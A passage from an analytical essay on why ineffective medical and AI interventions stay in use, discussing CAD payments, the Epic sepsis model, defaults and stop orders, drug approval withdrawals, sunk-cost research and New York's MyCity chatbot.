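Clinics kept using computer-aided detection (CAD) anyway. Keen and colleagues surveyed US mammography facilities and found that about 92% of those with digital equipment used CAD in 2016, nearly the same share as in 2008. By 2018 Medicare no longer paid separately for CAD, and a single payment covered the mammogram whether or not the radiologist had used it.

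### What payment explains

A clinic that read 10,000 screening mammograms a year and earned an additional $7 for each one read with CAD would receive $70,000 a year from the software, whether or not its marks helped. A manager who wanted to switch it off would have had to justify the lost income to colleagues and show that the software was useless, but keeping it required no evidence. A vendor could sell the product on the income alone. It also had little reason to fund a large trial after approval, because sales were already close to universal, so a good result could hardly raise them and a bad one could destroy them.

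The timing supports this account, since CAD use grew rapidly after the payment increase. So does the Florida study, in which for-profit hospitals moved quickly to more expensive stents but did not respond to doubts especially quickly. Lehman and colleagues concluded that insurers were paying more for CAD with no established benefit to women.

Payment cannot be the whole explanation. American units also kept up tight blood-sugar control, which brought hospitals more work and no obvious profit. Clinics had other reasons to keep CAD, too. It was already installed, and a radiologist who had ignored or switched off a warning might worry about a lawsuit if a cancer turned up later. Ending the separate payment removed a reason to buy CAD but gave clinics that already had it little reason to uninstall it.

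The same thing can happen even if insurers don't pay a fee for the use of an AI tool. For example, a hospital that buys software because it captures more billable detail in patients' notes can earn income from it whether or not the notes are better. If the person deciding whether to continue would lose revenue by stopping, the case for continuing needs a check from someone whose budget does not depend on the decision.

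### Newer AI in breast screening

CAD's failure would be a poor reason to reject current AI for mammography. In the MASAI trial in Sweden, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or in the usual way. European screening programmes normally follow guidelines that call for two radiologists to read each mammogram independently, as *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2012) explains. In MASAI, the AI scored each woman's risk. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI's marks available to them.

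Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per thousand women in the AI group and 5.0 in the group screened as usual, with almost the same rate of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. A better measure is how many cancers appear between screenings, since these include the ones that screening missed. Gommers and colleagues reported in 2026 that the AI group had 1.55 of these cancers per thousand women and the other group had 1.76. The difference could have been chance, but the result met the trial's aim of showing that AI support was no worse.

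The software is much better than it was in 1998, but the two programmes were also designed differently. American clinics added CAD to a single radiologist's reading, so it could only help by improving that reading, and it took more time. MASAI used AI to replace some of the second readings, so it could be useful for saving labour even if accuracy stayed the same. The Swedish researchers also randomized women while most programmes still read mammograms the old way, so few clinics would have had to stop using AI if the result had been bad.

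A US clinic should be careful about applying the result, because only one radiologist reads each mammogram and there is no second reading for AI to replace. The clinic would instead need evidence that AI improves on a single reader, which CAD failed to do.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis kills many hospital patients, and early treatment saves lives, so guidelines strongly recommend screening for it. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that makes electronic patient records, released a model that scores each patient's sepsis risk from the data in their record. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

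The model performed worse outside the company. *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan team found 0.63. This measure is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients.

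*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results at other hospitals ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. One weakness was that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the alert may come after they have thought of it themselves.

Epic responded with a new version in November 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, and it beat the old version at all of them. The old version's area under the curve ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 at these sites. When they set the new version's alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases,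 the results were as follows:

| Health system | Study data begin | Area under the curve | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases without a usable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon Health & Science University | August 2023 | 0.85 | 26% | 15% |
| MetroHealth | October 2023 | 0.92 | 20% | 20% |
| Emory | August 2024 | 0.90 | 25% | 10% |
| University of Michigan | November 2024 | 0.82 | 13% | 30% |

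The last column counts patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores that early, so the researchers left these patients out of the other figures. Staff would also have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that develops within the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, testing the model locally and having nurses, or teams in meetings, sort true alarms from false ones. Their recommendations do not include switching the model off, and the study did not examine whether the alerts save lives.

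All four health systems used the old model, which several independent teams had found to perform poorly, to trigger alerts until they installed the new one. Michigan was one of them, and its data on the new version begin more than three years after the university's own researchers published the old model's poor result. The ideal comparison would have run both versions without alerts, but Wong and colleagues write that this was not feasible because the hospitals were "dependent on these models for clinical care".

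The four health systems behaved much like the Florida hospitals that waited for a better stent. They stopped using the old model when its successor was ready. Replacement can be a sensible way to stop, and some hospitals use it deliberately. But the study could include only hospitals that had installed the new version, so it would have missed any that switched the alerts off for good after reading the 2021 result. Epic's customer figures don't count such hospitals either.

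The new version has only partly replaced the original. In August 2025, nearly three years after its release, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organizations were still using the original. The new version needs local tuning, which may be too much work for some of them. Others may have tested the original on their own patients and found that it worked well enough, which its best results elsewhere suggest is possible. But hospitals commonly install sepsis tools without testing them locally, so many of these organizations may not know whether the original works well enough for their patients.

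Epic could have ended the uncertainty by withdrawing the first version. *Impact of Trials on Clinical Practice* describes a London hospital that stopped using a sepsis drug, recombinant activated protein C, after a negative trial came out and the drug was taken off the market. Steroids for the same condition also had a negative trial but stayed on the market, and the hospital only reduced their use.

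## How do defaults keep an intervention in use?

After a negative trial, a hospital's use of a treatment continues until someone acts to stop it, unless a supplier or regulator withdraws the product. Defaults keep an intervention in use at two levels. A point-of-use default determines what a patient or employee gets if nobody makes a choice, such as a heart monitor staying on or software transcribing a meeting. A standing approval is permission to use the intervention at all, and it usually lasts until somebody revokes it. Hospitals have run experiments on point-of-use defaults, while the evidence on standing approvals comes mostly from drug regulation. For AI, much of the argument rests on analogy with both.

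### Why doing nothing wins

Defaults keep an intervention in use because doing nothing takes less effort than stopping it. In most hospitals, removing a urinary catheter takes four steps, according to Infection Control Today's *Reminding Staff to Remove Catheters Reduces Infections by Half*: a doctor notices it, recognizes that the patient no longer needs it, and writes an order, and then a nurse takes it out. Leaving it in takes no steps, although the risk of infection grows each day.

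An intervention also often stays in use without anyone having decided to continue it. According to *Written reminders can reduce the length of time patients have urinary catheters*, more than a third of attending physicians, the senior doctors responsible for a patient's care, do not know that their patient has a catheter. A trial showing that long catheterization is harmful would not help these doctors, because they do not know that it applies to their patient.

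A default can also look like advice. Hospitals give doctors order sets, which are ready-made lists of tests and treatments for a condition. At Christiana Care, a hospital system in Delaware, the order set for migraine used to include heart monitoring, although the physician who led its reform said 99% of migraine patients do not need it. A junior doctor who found monitoring on the hospital's list could reasonably assume the hospital recommended it.

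Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If an intervention continues because stopping it takes effort, stopping should be automatic. If people treat the default as advice, the hospital should change the advice. If nobody considers whether to stop, someone has to raise the question. Hospitals have tried all of these remedies, often several at once.

### Heart monitors with an end time

Telemetry is continuous monitoring of a patient's heart rhythm. Hospitals use it on many patients who gain nothing from it, which costs money and sets off so many irrelevant alarms that staff stop reacting to them. *Cardiac telemetry* (Today's Hospitalist, 2014) describes how Christiana Care rebuilt its ordering system around the American Heart Association's guidelines in March 2013. Doctors ordering telemetry outside intensive care had to choose from 17 conditions, each with a fixed duration, after which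 monitoring stopped if the patient was stable. Doctors with another reason could choose "other", which allowed 24 hours of monitoring, renewable daily. Christiana Care also removed telemetry from order sets for conditions where the guidelines did not support it.

Weekly telemetry orders at Christiana Care fell from 1,032 to 593, and the average time on a monitor fell from 57.8 to 30.9 hours, according to The Hospitalist's *A randomized trial of telemetry use is needed*. Together, these reductions cut total use by about 70%. Deaths and emergency calls did not rise. But the study had no comparison group, and Christiana Care changed the order sets, the list of accepted reasons and the end times at the same time. The new order sets and list of reasons probably explain more of the fall in orders, while the end times probably explain more of the fall in duration.

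The nurses also worried about monitoring ending automatically. They used to discuss with doctors when a patient could safely come off the monitor, and without that conversation a nurse could be left responsible for the decision. The team added three questions about the patient's condition that a nurse had to answer before monitoring stopped. It also allowed monitoring with no end time for a few dangerous conditions, but only cardiologists could order it.

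Setting an end time sometimes does little by itself to reduce an intervention's use. The Veterans Affairs hospital in Durham, North Carolina, stopped heart monitoring after 72 hours unless a doctor renewed the order, and in November 2013 it shortened the limit to 48 hours. Boggan, Navar-Boggan and colleagues compared the 12 weeks before the change with the 16 weeks after it in *Reductions in Telemetry Order Duration Do Not Reduce Telemetry Utilization*. The average order fell from 66.6 to 44.5 hours, but doctors wrote more orders, about 2.2 per monitored hospital stay instead of 1.7. Monitoring time per patient fell only from 59.3 to 56.3 hours, which could easily be due to chance.

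Durham tested a shorter limit, so a hospital that starts with no limit might still gain from introducing one. But the result shows how an expiry date can become a chore. Durham's doctors did not have to give a reason for renewing, and the hospital offered no guidance on who needed monitoring. Boggan and colleagues suggest requiring an explicit justification. The hour of expiry may matter too. In *A Multimodal Quality Improvement Initiative to Reduce Non-ICU Telemetry Overutilization*, a community hospital set orders to expire at noon on the second day so that the team would consider renewal during its daily rounds.

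Nader Najafi, a hospital physician in San Francisco, called for a randomized trial in response to the Christiana Care results, and later ran one. *Assessment of a Targeted Electronic Health Record Intervention to Reduce Telemetry Duration* (Najafi, Cucina and colleagues, 2018) tested an on-screen alert, which six medical teams got and six did not. The alert appeared when a monitoring order outlasted the recommended time, but only in the daytime and while the doctor was already entering orders. Monitoring did not stop automatically, and the doctor could end it, order it again or dismiss the message.

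Over six months, patients in the alert group spent an average of 41.3 hours on a monitor, compared with 50.0 hours in the other group, and did not have more emergencies. The randomization was limited, because the researchers sorted the 12 teams into two blocks and in effect made a single random choice. A lasting difference between the blocks could have produced part of the gap, although a big difference is less likely because the hospital assigned patients to teams largely in order of arrival.

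The doctors ended monitoring after 62% of the 200 alerts, so in most cases the monitor had been running without anyone wanting it. In the rest they reordered it, kept the existing order or closed the window. *Tell-a provider about tele* describes a larger rollout with similar results, at 11 hospitals in a public system. The alert appeared 52,682 times, and doctors ended monitoring after 53% of the alerts. They ordered it again within a day in only 2.6% of cases. Use fell at every hospital, by between 9% and 30%.

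Asking the question therefore removes a good deal of unwanted monitoring, but much less than the 70% at Christiana Care. Najafi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which monitoring orders expired after a set time. In that study, the software change alone achieved a reduction close to the 17% that Najafi and colleagues found, while a group that also had measures hospitals usually add, such as training and feedback, achieved 65%.

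### Catheters that come out unless someone objects

Hospitals have used both reminders and stop orders for urinary catheters. A reminder can be a sticker on the patient's chart or a message on the screen. A stop order ends the catheter's use unless a doctor renews it, and some versions let a nurse remove the catheter without asking a doctor. Meddings and colleagues pooled studies of both approaches and found that they cut catheter infections by about half.

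A guideline from the European Association of Urology Nurses (EAUN) recommends stop orders for catheters, noting that reminders had some effect but not a statistically significant one. This is a fairly weak reason to prefer stop orders. In the pooled studies, reminders shortened catheter use by more on average than stop orders did, but the results varied so much between studies that chance could not be excluded. Hospitals that used either method did not have to reinsert catheters more often, which suggests that most of the removed ones had served no purpose.

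### Albuterol, and a disputed story about it

Bronchiolitis is a viral lung infection that makes infants wheeze. Doctors often treat it with albuterol, an asthma drug that does not help most of these infants. In *Implementation has a playbook. De-implementation has a prayer*, Joseph, a physician at the consultancy Nordic, writes that an earlier order set at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia left albuterol out, and that doctors responded by abandoning the order set and finding the drug elsewhere. Joseph uses this as an example of how not to stop a treatment.

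Michelle Dunn, the physician who led the project, gives a different account. In Consultant360's *Michelle Dunn, MD, on Reducing Albuterol Use in Children With Bronchiolitis*, she says the previous order set, from 2013, suggested a possible trial of albuterol, in line with national guidelines at the time. After the American Academy of Pediatrics advised against the drug in 2014, the team chose to keep it on the list with the label "not recommended for routine use". Joseph may be describing another version of the order set, but the hospital's own accounts don't confirm that doctors worked around a missing option.

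Christiana Care's experience also counts against Joseph's general claim that removing an item from an order set doesn't work. Christiana Care removed monitoring from many of its order sets, and weekly orders fell by 43%. Removing an item may work when doctors ordered it mainly because it was on the list, and fail when they actively want it. Dunn thought Philadelphia's doctors wanted albuterol, since they kept prescribing it in the hope of helping the child in front of them, even though they knew it generally didn't work.

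The label did coincide with a large fall in albuterol use. *Reducing Albuterol Use in Children With Bronchiolitis* (Dunn, Muthu and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of emergency patients with bronchiolitis who received albuterol dropped from 43% to 20%, well below the target of 35%. Among children admitted to the hospital, it dropped from 18% to 11%, slightly above the target of 10%. Admissions and return visits did not change.

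The hospital had no comparison group, and it introduced the label alongside training for nurses, respiratory therapists and doctors, and weekly data on albuterol use. Use was probably falling already. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Reducing Albuterol Use in Children with Bronchiolitis*, a short web summary, puts use at 68%, 44% and 18% over three winters. If the 44% is for the winter before the redesign, as the study's figure of 43% suggests, use had fallen by about a third before the label appeared. The national guideline may explain some of the decline, although Joseph writes that its effect faded within weeks.

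### Approvals that last until someone revokes them

All of these hospitals left the treatment approved. Revoking an approval is a different task, and US drug regulation shows how slow it can be. Under accelerated approval, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows a drug for a serious condition onto the market on early evidence, and the manufacturer must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. If the trial fails, the drug stays approved until the FDA withdraws the approval.

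The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. In the confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, reported in early 2019, 11.0% of those on the drug gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo. An FDA advisory panel voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal that October. The agency formally proposed withdrawal a year later, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022. A second panel voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. Doctors could still prescribe the drug until its approval ended in April 2023, four years after the trial result.

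The default was one of several causes. The manufacturer had sales to protect, and some obstetricians argued in good faith that the trial had recruited too few high-risk American women and that no other approved treatment existed. But under the rules, patients continued to receive the drug during the dispute even though it had failed its trial, and each month of delay favoured the side that wanted to keep it.

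Makena was an extreme case. A 2021 *BMJ* review by Gyawali, Rome and Kesselheim found 18 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs whose confirmatory trials had been negative. Most of these approvals had ended, 11 because the manufacturer voluntarily withdrew the use and one because the FDA revoked it. The other six remained on the label.

A law Congress passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and requires companies to report progress every 180 days. The law also replaced the old hearing with a faster withdrawal procedure, in which the company still gets written notice, a meeting and a chance to appeal. This makes withdrawal easier, but an approval still continues by default until the FDA acts to end it.

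The European Union's conditional drug authorizations do expire after one year unless regulators renew them, but renewal can become routine, as it did in Durham. Translarna, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, received a conditional authorization in 2014. A trial missed its main goal in 2015, but regulators kept renewing the authorization for years. Their scientific committee first advised against renewal in 2023, and the authorization ended in March 2025.

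### AI that arrives switched on

Large suppliers now openly add AI to software that customers already have, a practice city officials described to Kawakami and colleagues. In January 2025 Google stopped selling its Gemini assistant as an optional extra for business customers of Workspace, its email and office suite, and built it into the standard plans at a higher price. A firm that had considered and declined the extra now had the features and paid for them. Its earlier refusal had no effect, and its remaining choice was whether to turn the features off.

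Suppliers can also make the option to decline a feature hard to find. In October 2025 Australia's consumer regulator sued Microsoft over how it added the Copilot assistant to home subscriptions for its office software and raised the price. The regulator alleged that Microsoft told about 2.7 million customers to accept the change or cancel, without mentioning a cheaper plan without Copilot. Customers allegedly saw that plan only after they started to cancel. Microsoft apologized and offered refunds to customers who switched to the cheaper plan.

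In January 2026, Microsoft began turning on Anthropic's models in Copilot by default for most business customers, but left them off by default in the EU and the UK. If similar firms in the two groups ended up with very different levels of use, the default would be the most likely reason, apart from differences in law and attitudes to data.

These cases show that suppliers set the defaults. The evidence on how much defaults change what organizations end up using comes from medicine, so applying it to AI is an inference, which should hold better for some features than others. Software that joins and transcribes every meeting until someone stops it resembles a heart monitor with no end time. An assistant that opens only when an employee clicks a button is more like a drug in an order set, since someone still has to choose it. A firm could leave such a button on for years with hardly anyone pressing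 it, and the downsides would mostly be the licence fee and the assistant's access to data.

### Pilots without an end date

A pilot with no end date can stay in use by default, as if it had been approved, without anyone formally approving it. S&P Global's description of projects that linger in limited deployment fits this pattern, but its summary does not include how many had end dates, so it cannot show that missing end dates keep projects going. Some may linger because they are useful in only one department.

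The medical experiments suggest replacing an open-ended pilot with one that ends unless someone justifies renewing it. Suppose a council tries a transcription tool for six months, and use ends on a fixed day unless the head of service renews it. If renewal takes one click, Durham's result suggests that the head will renew. If the head must state how much time the tool has saved compared with typing, and an unfavourable answer ends the trial, the head has to make an actual decision. The US government applies a related idea by requiring federal agencies to stop using high-impact AI that does not meet minimum safeguards.

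An automatic end also needs a check like the nurses' three questions. Switching off a tool mid-case without checking who relies on it could harm the people it was meant to serve.

### Toolkits that skip the question

Organizations often assess AI with toolkits, which are sets of questions or templates for responsible development. Chappidi and Singh cite Kawakami and colleagues, who found that most of these toolkits assume the organization has already decided to develop the system. Some guides mention declining or decommissioning a system, but they often don't specify when that would be appropriate.

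A toolkit of this kind resembles an order set with one option missing, in this case the option not to proceed. A team can answer every question about bias, privacy and monitoring and finish with a list of improvements to a system it should never have started. Philadelphia's experience suggests adding the missing option explicitly, with a short statement of when to choose it. The analogy is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested whether this would change what AI teams decide. It also fits buyers less well, because most toolkits address developers.

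In Chappidi and Singh's survey, many of the practitioners who had abandoned a system said their organization was likely to return to it, for example if staff had "more time". Organizations thus tend to reconsider refusals but not approvals. Chappidi and Singh recommend that toolkits prompt organizations to write down the conditions for reviving an abandoned system. An organization could write a similar list for each system it approves, stating which results would reopen the decision and when someone will check for them.

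## Do sunk costs keep failing systems going?

Defaults keep a system running when nobody reviews it, but when somebody reviews a system, finds that it is failing and keeps it anyway, the usual explanation is sunk costs. Economists hold that only future costs and benefits should count in that decision, because no choice made now can recover money already spent.

Past spending can still matter because of what it bought. If a council has paid to connect a transcription tool to its case records, continuing with that tool is cheaper than starting again with another, and that saving is a valid reason to continue because it lies in the future. The council makes a mistake if it continues because stopping would "waste" the money it spent on the connection. The two arguments sound similar in a meeting, so an outsider often can't tell which one kept a project going.

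### What the experiments found

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running an airline that had spent $10 million developing a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90% complete, a competitor began selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the rest of the research money to finish the project. Other students read about the same competitor, but their airline had not started developing a plane. An employee proposed spending the last $1 million of its research money on one, and only 10 of 60 students agreed.

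Students who had "invested" in the plane also rated its chance of financial success higher, at 41 out of 100 on average compared with 34 for the other students. A manager who has bought an AI tool might therefore sincerely expect more from it than a newcomer would.

In the one experiment with real money, a university theatre sold season tickets at $15 or at a randomly assigned discount. Over the first five plays, people who paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, and those with discounts used about 3.3. The difference disappeared over the last five plays. The study had only 54 people, and the earlier difference was statistically significant only by a lenient standard.

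Another of their results is less convincing than it looks. Students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin for the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more. Just over half chose Michigan. But when a different group imagined winning either trip, about half still chose Michigan. This group had spent nothing, so some of them may have taken the higher price as a sign of a better trip.

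Learning the rule did not seem to help. In a repeat of the ski question, about a third of economics students chose Michigan, although they had covered sunk costs that semester. About a third of the psychology students did too, whether or not they had taken economics.

Researchers later pooled about 100 results from studies published between 1976 and 2013 and found an average effect of 0.50 standard deviations. This means that a typical person who has already spent money is more eager to continue than about 69% of people who have not. The effect was 0.58 for decisions about using something already paid for and 0.44 for decisions about putting more money into an unfinished project, but this difference could be due to chance. Delay weakened the effect on use, as in the theatre, but a long delay strengthened it for unfinished projects. If that holds outside the laboratory, an organization that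 has spent years building its own AI system will find it harder to stop than one whose staff have gradually stopped using a subscription.

Most of these studies used invented scenarios, and many used student participants. *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* adds that researchers have rarely checked whether different scenarios measure the same thing. Studies of real purchases have sometimes found no sunk cost effect. When Ashraf and colleagues sold a water purifier to households in Zambia at different prices, those who paid more did not use it more.

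### Responsibility for the first decision

Barry Staw, who studied behaviour in organizations, suggested in 1976 that people put more into a failing course of action to justify themselves. In his experiment, business students allocated a company's money and then learned how their choice had turned out. Those responsible for a choice that had gone badly then put more money into it than those whose choice had gone well.

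Other researchers have had trouble replicating this. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a public register of replications, lists one mixed and one failed replication. In the failed one, *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), the 365 participants simply invested more in the more promising projects. A preregistered attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support. The general sunk-cost effect therefore has stronger experimental support than the idea that responsibility drives it.

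There may also be a social reward for persisting. Umphres (2020) ran experiments with 2,754 American adults, who rated decision-makers as more competent and warmer if they put in more money after an earlier investment. Without the earlier investment, the pattern reversed. A manager who follows the rule and ignores sunk costs may therefore look worse to colleagues.

### Do doctors fall for it?

If sunk costs explained why medical practices persist, doctors should show the effect in their treatment decisions. The few direct tests mostly suggest that they don't. Bornstein, Emler and Chapman (1999), in *Rationality in Medical Treatment Decisions*, gave medical residents hypothetical cases and found that the time or money already invested in a treatment did not affect their judgement of it. The same residents did show the effect in non-medical scenarios.

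In *Assessment of the Sunk-Cost Effect in Clinical Decision-Making*, Braverman and Blumenthal-Barby (2014) surveyed 389 health care providers at an American medical centre. The providers overcompensated for sunk costs, leaning away from treatments that had more invested in them. More than one in ten still recommended continuing a treatment that wasn't working, so they must have had reasons other than sunk costs.

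These studies concern one patient's treatment and did not test whether past investment makes a department keep a practice it has spent ten years teaching, or a hospital keep a machine it has bought. Research on low-value care seldom tests that either. *Relative importance and interactions of factors influencing low-value care provision*, an experiment with Swedish primary care doctors, varied factors such as the patient's request, the credibility of the evidence and the cost of the practice, but not past investment. Sunk costs may therefore help explain why practices persist in medicine, but there is little direct evidence that they do. Clinics that kept computer-aided detection had simpler reasons, since they earned money from it for years and the installed software was easy to leave running.

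### What weakens escalation

The best evidence from real organizations comes from banks. A bank sets money aside as a provision when it expects a loan to fail, and writes the loan off when it gives up on repayment. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 California banks for nine years. Turnover among senior managers predicted provisions and write-offs, but neither predicted turnover. The managers who had made the loans seem to have been slower than their successors to admit that the loans were bad.

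The timing makes it less likely that banks were dismissing managers after announcing losses, but something else could cause both the departures and the losses. *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* notes that chief executives tend to leave when their bank, the industry or the economy is doing badly. It therefore studies Indian banks where chief executives leave at a set retirement age, so their departures are less likely to result from bad conditions.

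New managers can also benefit from recognizing losses early, because they can blame a predecessor and later results look better by comparison. Self-interest could lead them to end failing systems, as clear judgement would, but it could also lead them to end systems that work.

An organization can't replace its managers every time it reviews a system, but it can give the review to someone who did not make the original decision. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, 1989) tested advice of this kind and found conditional support for it. The evidence is weaker for judging managers on how they decide instead of on how things turn out. In *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021) followed the original study as closely as they could but did not reproduce its result, then tried again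 with stronger pressure. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists the replication as failed.

### Software projects that ran on

Software projects escalated long before AI. In *Why Software Projects Escalate*, Keil, Mann and Rai (2000) surveyed information systems auditors and estimated that 30% to 40% of software projects escalate to some degree. Money already spent is only one possible reason. Some researchers argue that experiments often fail to separate its effect from the desire to finish a nearly complete job. For example, the plane that Arkes and Blumer's students wanted to complete was already 90% done.

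The London Stock Exchange spent years on Taurus, a system meant to replace paper share certificates, which cost the exchange and its partners hundreds of millions of pounds. According to *The Abilene Paradox of Escalation* (2004), the chief executive wanted to end the project but kept receiving assurances that everything was fine, and resigned the day after ending it. Researchers have suggested having an independent reviewer from another department or firm assess such projects, which would help with the lack of honest information in this account as well as with self-justification. Other executives could still conclude from the resignation that ending a project is more dangerous than letting it run.

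### What hospital executives stopped, and what they kept

Executives describe similar decisions about AI in *The AI tools that health systems retired in ’25*, a round-up by the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review. FMOL Health, a Louisiana hospital group, bought a billing tool meant to make coding easier for clinicians. The tool proved far more complex to install than FMOL had been told, and FMOL ended the contract before launch. No staff relied on the tool yet, and the contract evidently allowed an exit.

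Baptist Health South Florida dropped an AI "navigator" that advised patients where to seek care. Fewer than 100 patients a month used it, and nine times out of ten it sent them to urgent or emergency care when a better choice existed. Both numbers were easy to understand and hard to dispute. An executive deciding on a tool that saves some clinicians a little time would have less clear evidence.

John Muir Health in California continued its AI pilots despite disappointing results. Priti Patel, its chief medical information officer, said the problems included unexpected results, poor adoption, outcomes below projections and cost. The hospital continued because the vendors seemed to be "continuously iterating and improving based on our feedback". Patel added that adoption takes time and that the projects had taught the hospital useful things about AI.

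Nobody in the article mentions money already spent. This is weak evidence that sunk costs played no part, since few executives would give them as a reason, and these executives chose what to disclose.

### When is it sound to wait for the next version?

People can cite a forecast of improvement when their actual reason for continuing is sunk costs, but the forecast can also be right. Arkes and Blumer discuss a person who has waited a long time for a bus. Continuing to wait can be rational, because the bus becomes more likely to arrive with each minute. AI buyers may be in a similar position, since models improve so quickly that a tool that failed last year may work now. Epic's second sepsis model, for example, was much more accurate than its first.

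However, expecting a better version is mainly a reason to adopt that version when it arrives. It justifies keeping the present one only if leaving and coming back would cost more than staying, or if staying brings some other benefit. John Muir could reasonably claim such a benefit if its feedback shapes what the vendors fix. Mahaska Health, a one-hospital system in Iowa, also expected progress but stopped running separate AI pilots, partly because Epic was likely to build the same functions into the record system the hospital already used.

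The argument also depends on what went wrong. A better model might have stopped Baptist Health's navigator from sending so many people to emergency care, but it could not by itself have made patients open the app. Of John Muir's complaints, the unexpected results are the most likely to improve with a better model. Poor adoption may not improve if clinicians avoid a tool because it interrupts their work.

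There is always a next version, so a manager can use this argument indefinitely. A buyer can make it testable by asking the vendor which fault the new release will fix and when, and by deciding beforehand what result would be good enough. The consequences of waiting matter too. Continuing a quiet pilot among a few doctors may waste only licence fees and some time, but a public service that gives bad advice can harm people every day it stays up.

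### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. In March 2024, the newsrooms The Markup and THE CITY found that it told businesses they could take a cut of workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal in the city. Mayor Eric Adams kept the bot online and promised to fix it. TechRadar's *Faulty AI that told people to break the law* quotes him as saying that new technology needs a real environment "to iron out the kinks". The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that his chief adviser compared the bot to MapQuest, an online map service that made bad mistakes early on and improved.

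The city did upgrade the chatbot's model. Its technology chief, Matthew Fraser, told a council hearing in September 2024 that the city had moved from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 that summer, according to the transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024). Fraser maintained that errors had been rare outside the reported cases, but Council member Jennifer Gutiérrez said people had been getting inaccurate answers as recently as the previous week.

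In March 2025 the city widened the bot's scope from business questions to government services in general. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that users asked more than 2,200 questions that July and August, and that 50 of the 70 who rated an answer rated it badly. Dissatisfied users may be more likely to leave a rating, so this isn't an error rate. The technology office claimed more than 95% accuracy, but the auditors calculated between 84.8% and 92.7% for August when they counted every question asked.

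Some of the faults they found may have had little to do with the model's ability. The bot sometimes refused questions about trash collection, which it was supposed to answer, then answered them on a second try. It could find a summer camp for a "5 year old kid" but not for a "kid 5 year old". These problems could come from how the software searched city pages or screened questions, so a newer model might not fix them.

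The office had no plans to take the bot out of its test phase. It also rejected the auditors' recommendation to review whether to continue, change or end the wider MyCity programme, on which the city had spent more than $100 million, but said it would welcome a review of how the programme fitted the new administration's priorities.

Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026. Later that month, while discussing a $12 billion budget gap, he called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and promised to end it. A member of his transition team had seen the newsrooms' reporting and suggested cutting the bot to save money, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). By 4 February the city had taken it down.

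This is much what the bank study would predict. The public had known about the unlawful advice for 22 months, and the bot ended within weeks of Mamdani, who had not launched it, becoming mayor. Like a new bank chief, he also had an incentive to end it, since the chatbot was a vivid example of a predecessor's waste. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) called ending it "an easy move".

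Mayor Mamdani may have confused past and future costs in his financial argument for ending the bot. He said it was costing around half a million dollars, but The Markup noted that this was close to the nearly $600,000 reported cost of building its foundations, and that the cost of maintaining it was unclear. Ending the bot could save only the maintenance cost. The better reason to end it was that it was still giving business owners unreliable answers. A chatbot built on a 2026 model might do far better, but the city could build one after switching the old one off.

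By July 2026, City & State reported, the new mayor's administration was expanding a pilot of AI sensors that analyse street traffic and had not halted the AI uses already under way across city agencies. City Hall did not answer when asked whether it had identified any other unsuitable uses. The change of mayor ended a system that reporters had already exposed and that voters associated with Adams, but it is much less clear that it would end a tool that was failing without publicity inside an agency.

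## Who is blamed for acting, and who for holding back?

Zohran Mamdani could end New York's chatbot at little risk to himself, but a hospital manager who switches off a sepsis alert takes a bigger risk. If a patient then dies of sepsis, the family and the manager's superiors can ask why the alert was off. If the manager leaves it on and a patient dies because nurses, used to false alarms, ignored it, hardly anyone will trace the death to that decision.

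In laboratory studies, psychologists have often found that people judge harm more harshly when someone caused it by acting than when someone allowed it by doing nothing, a tendency they call omission bias. This tendency should make doctors hesitate to treat and managers hesitate to install software, but doctors commonly say they fear doing too little.

### When doing nothing is the unusual choice

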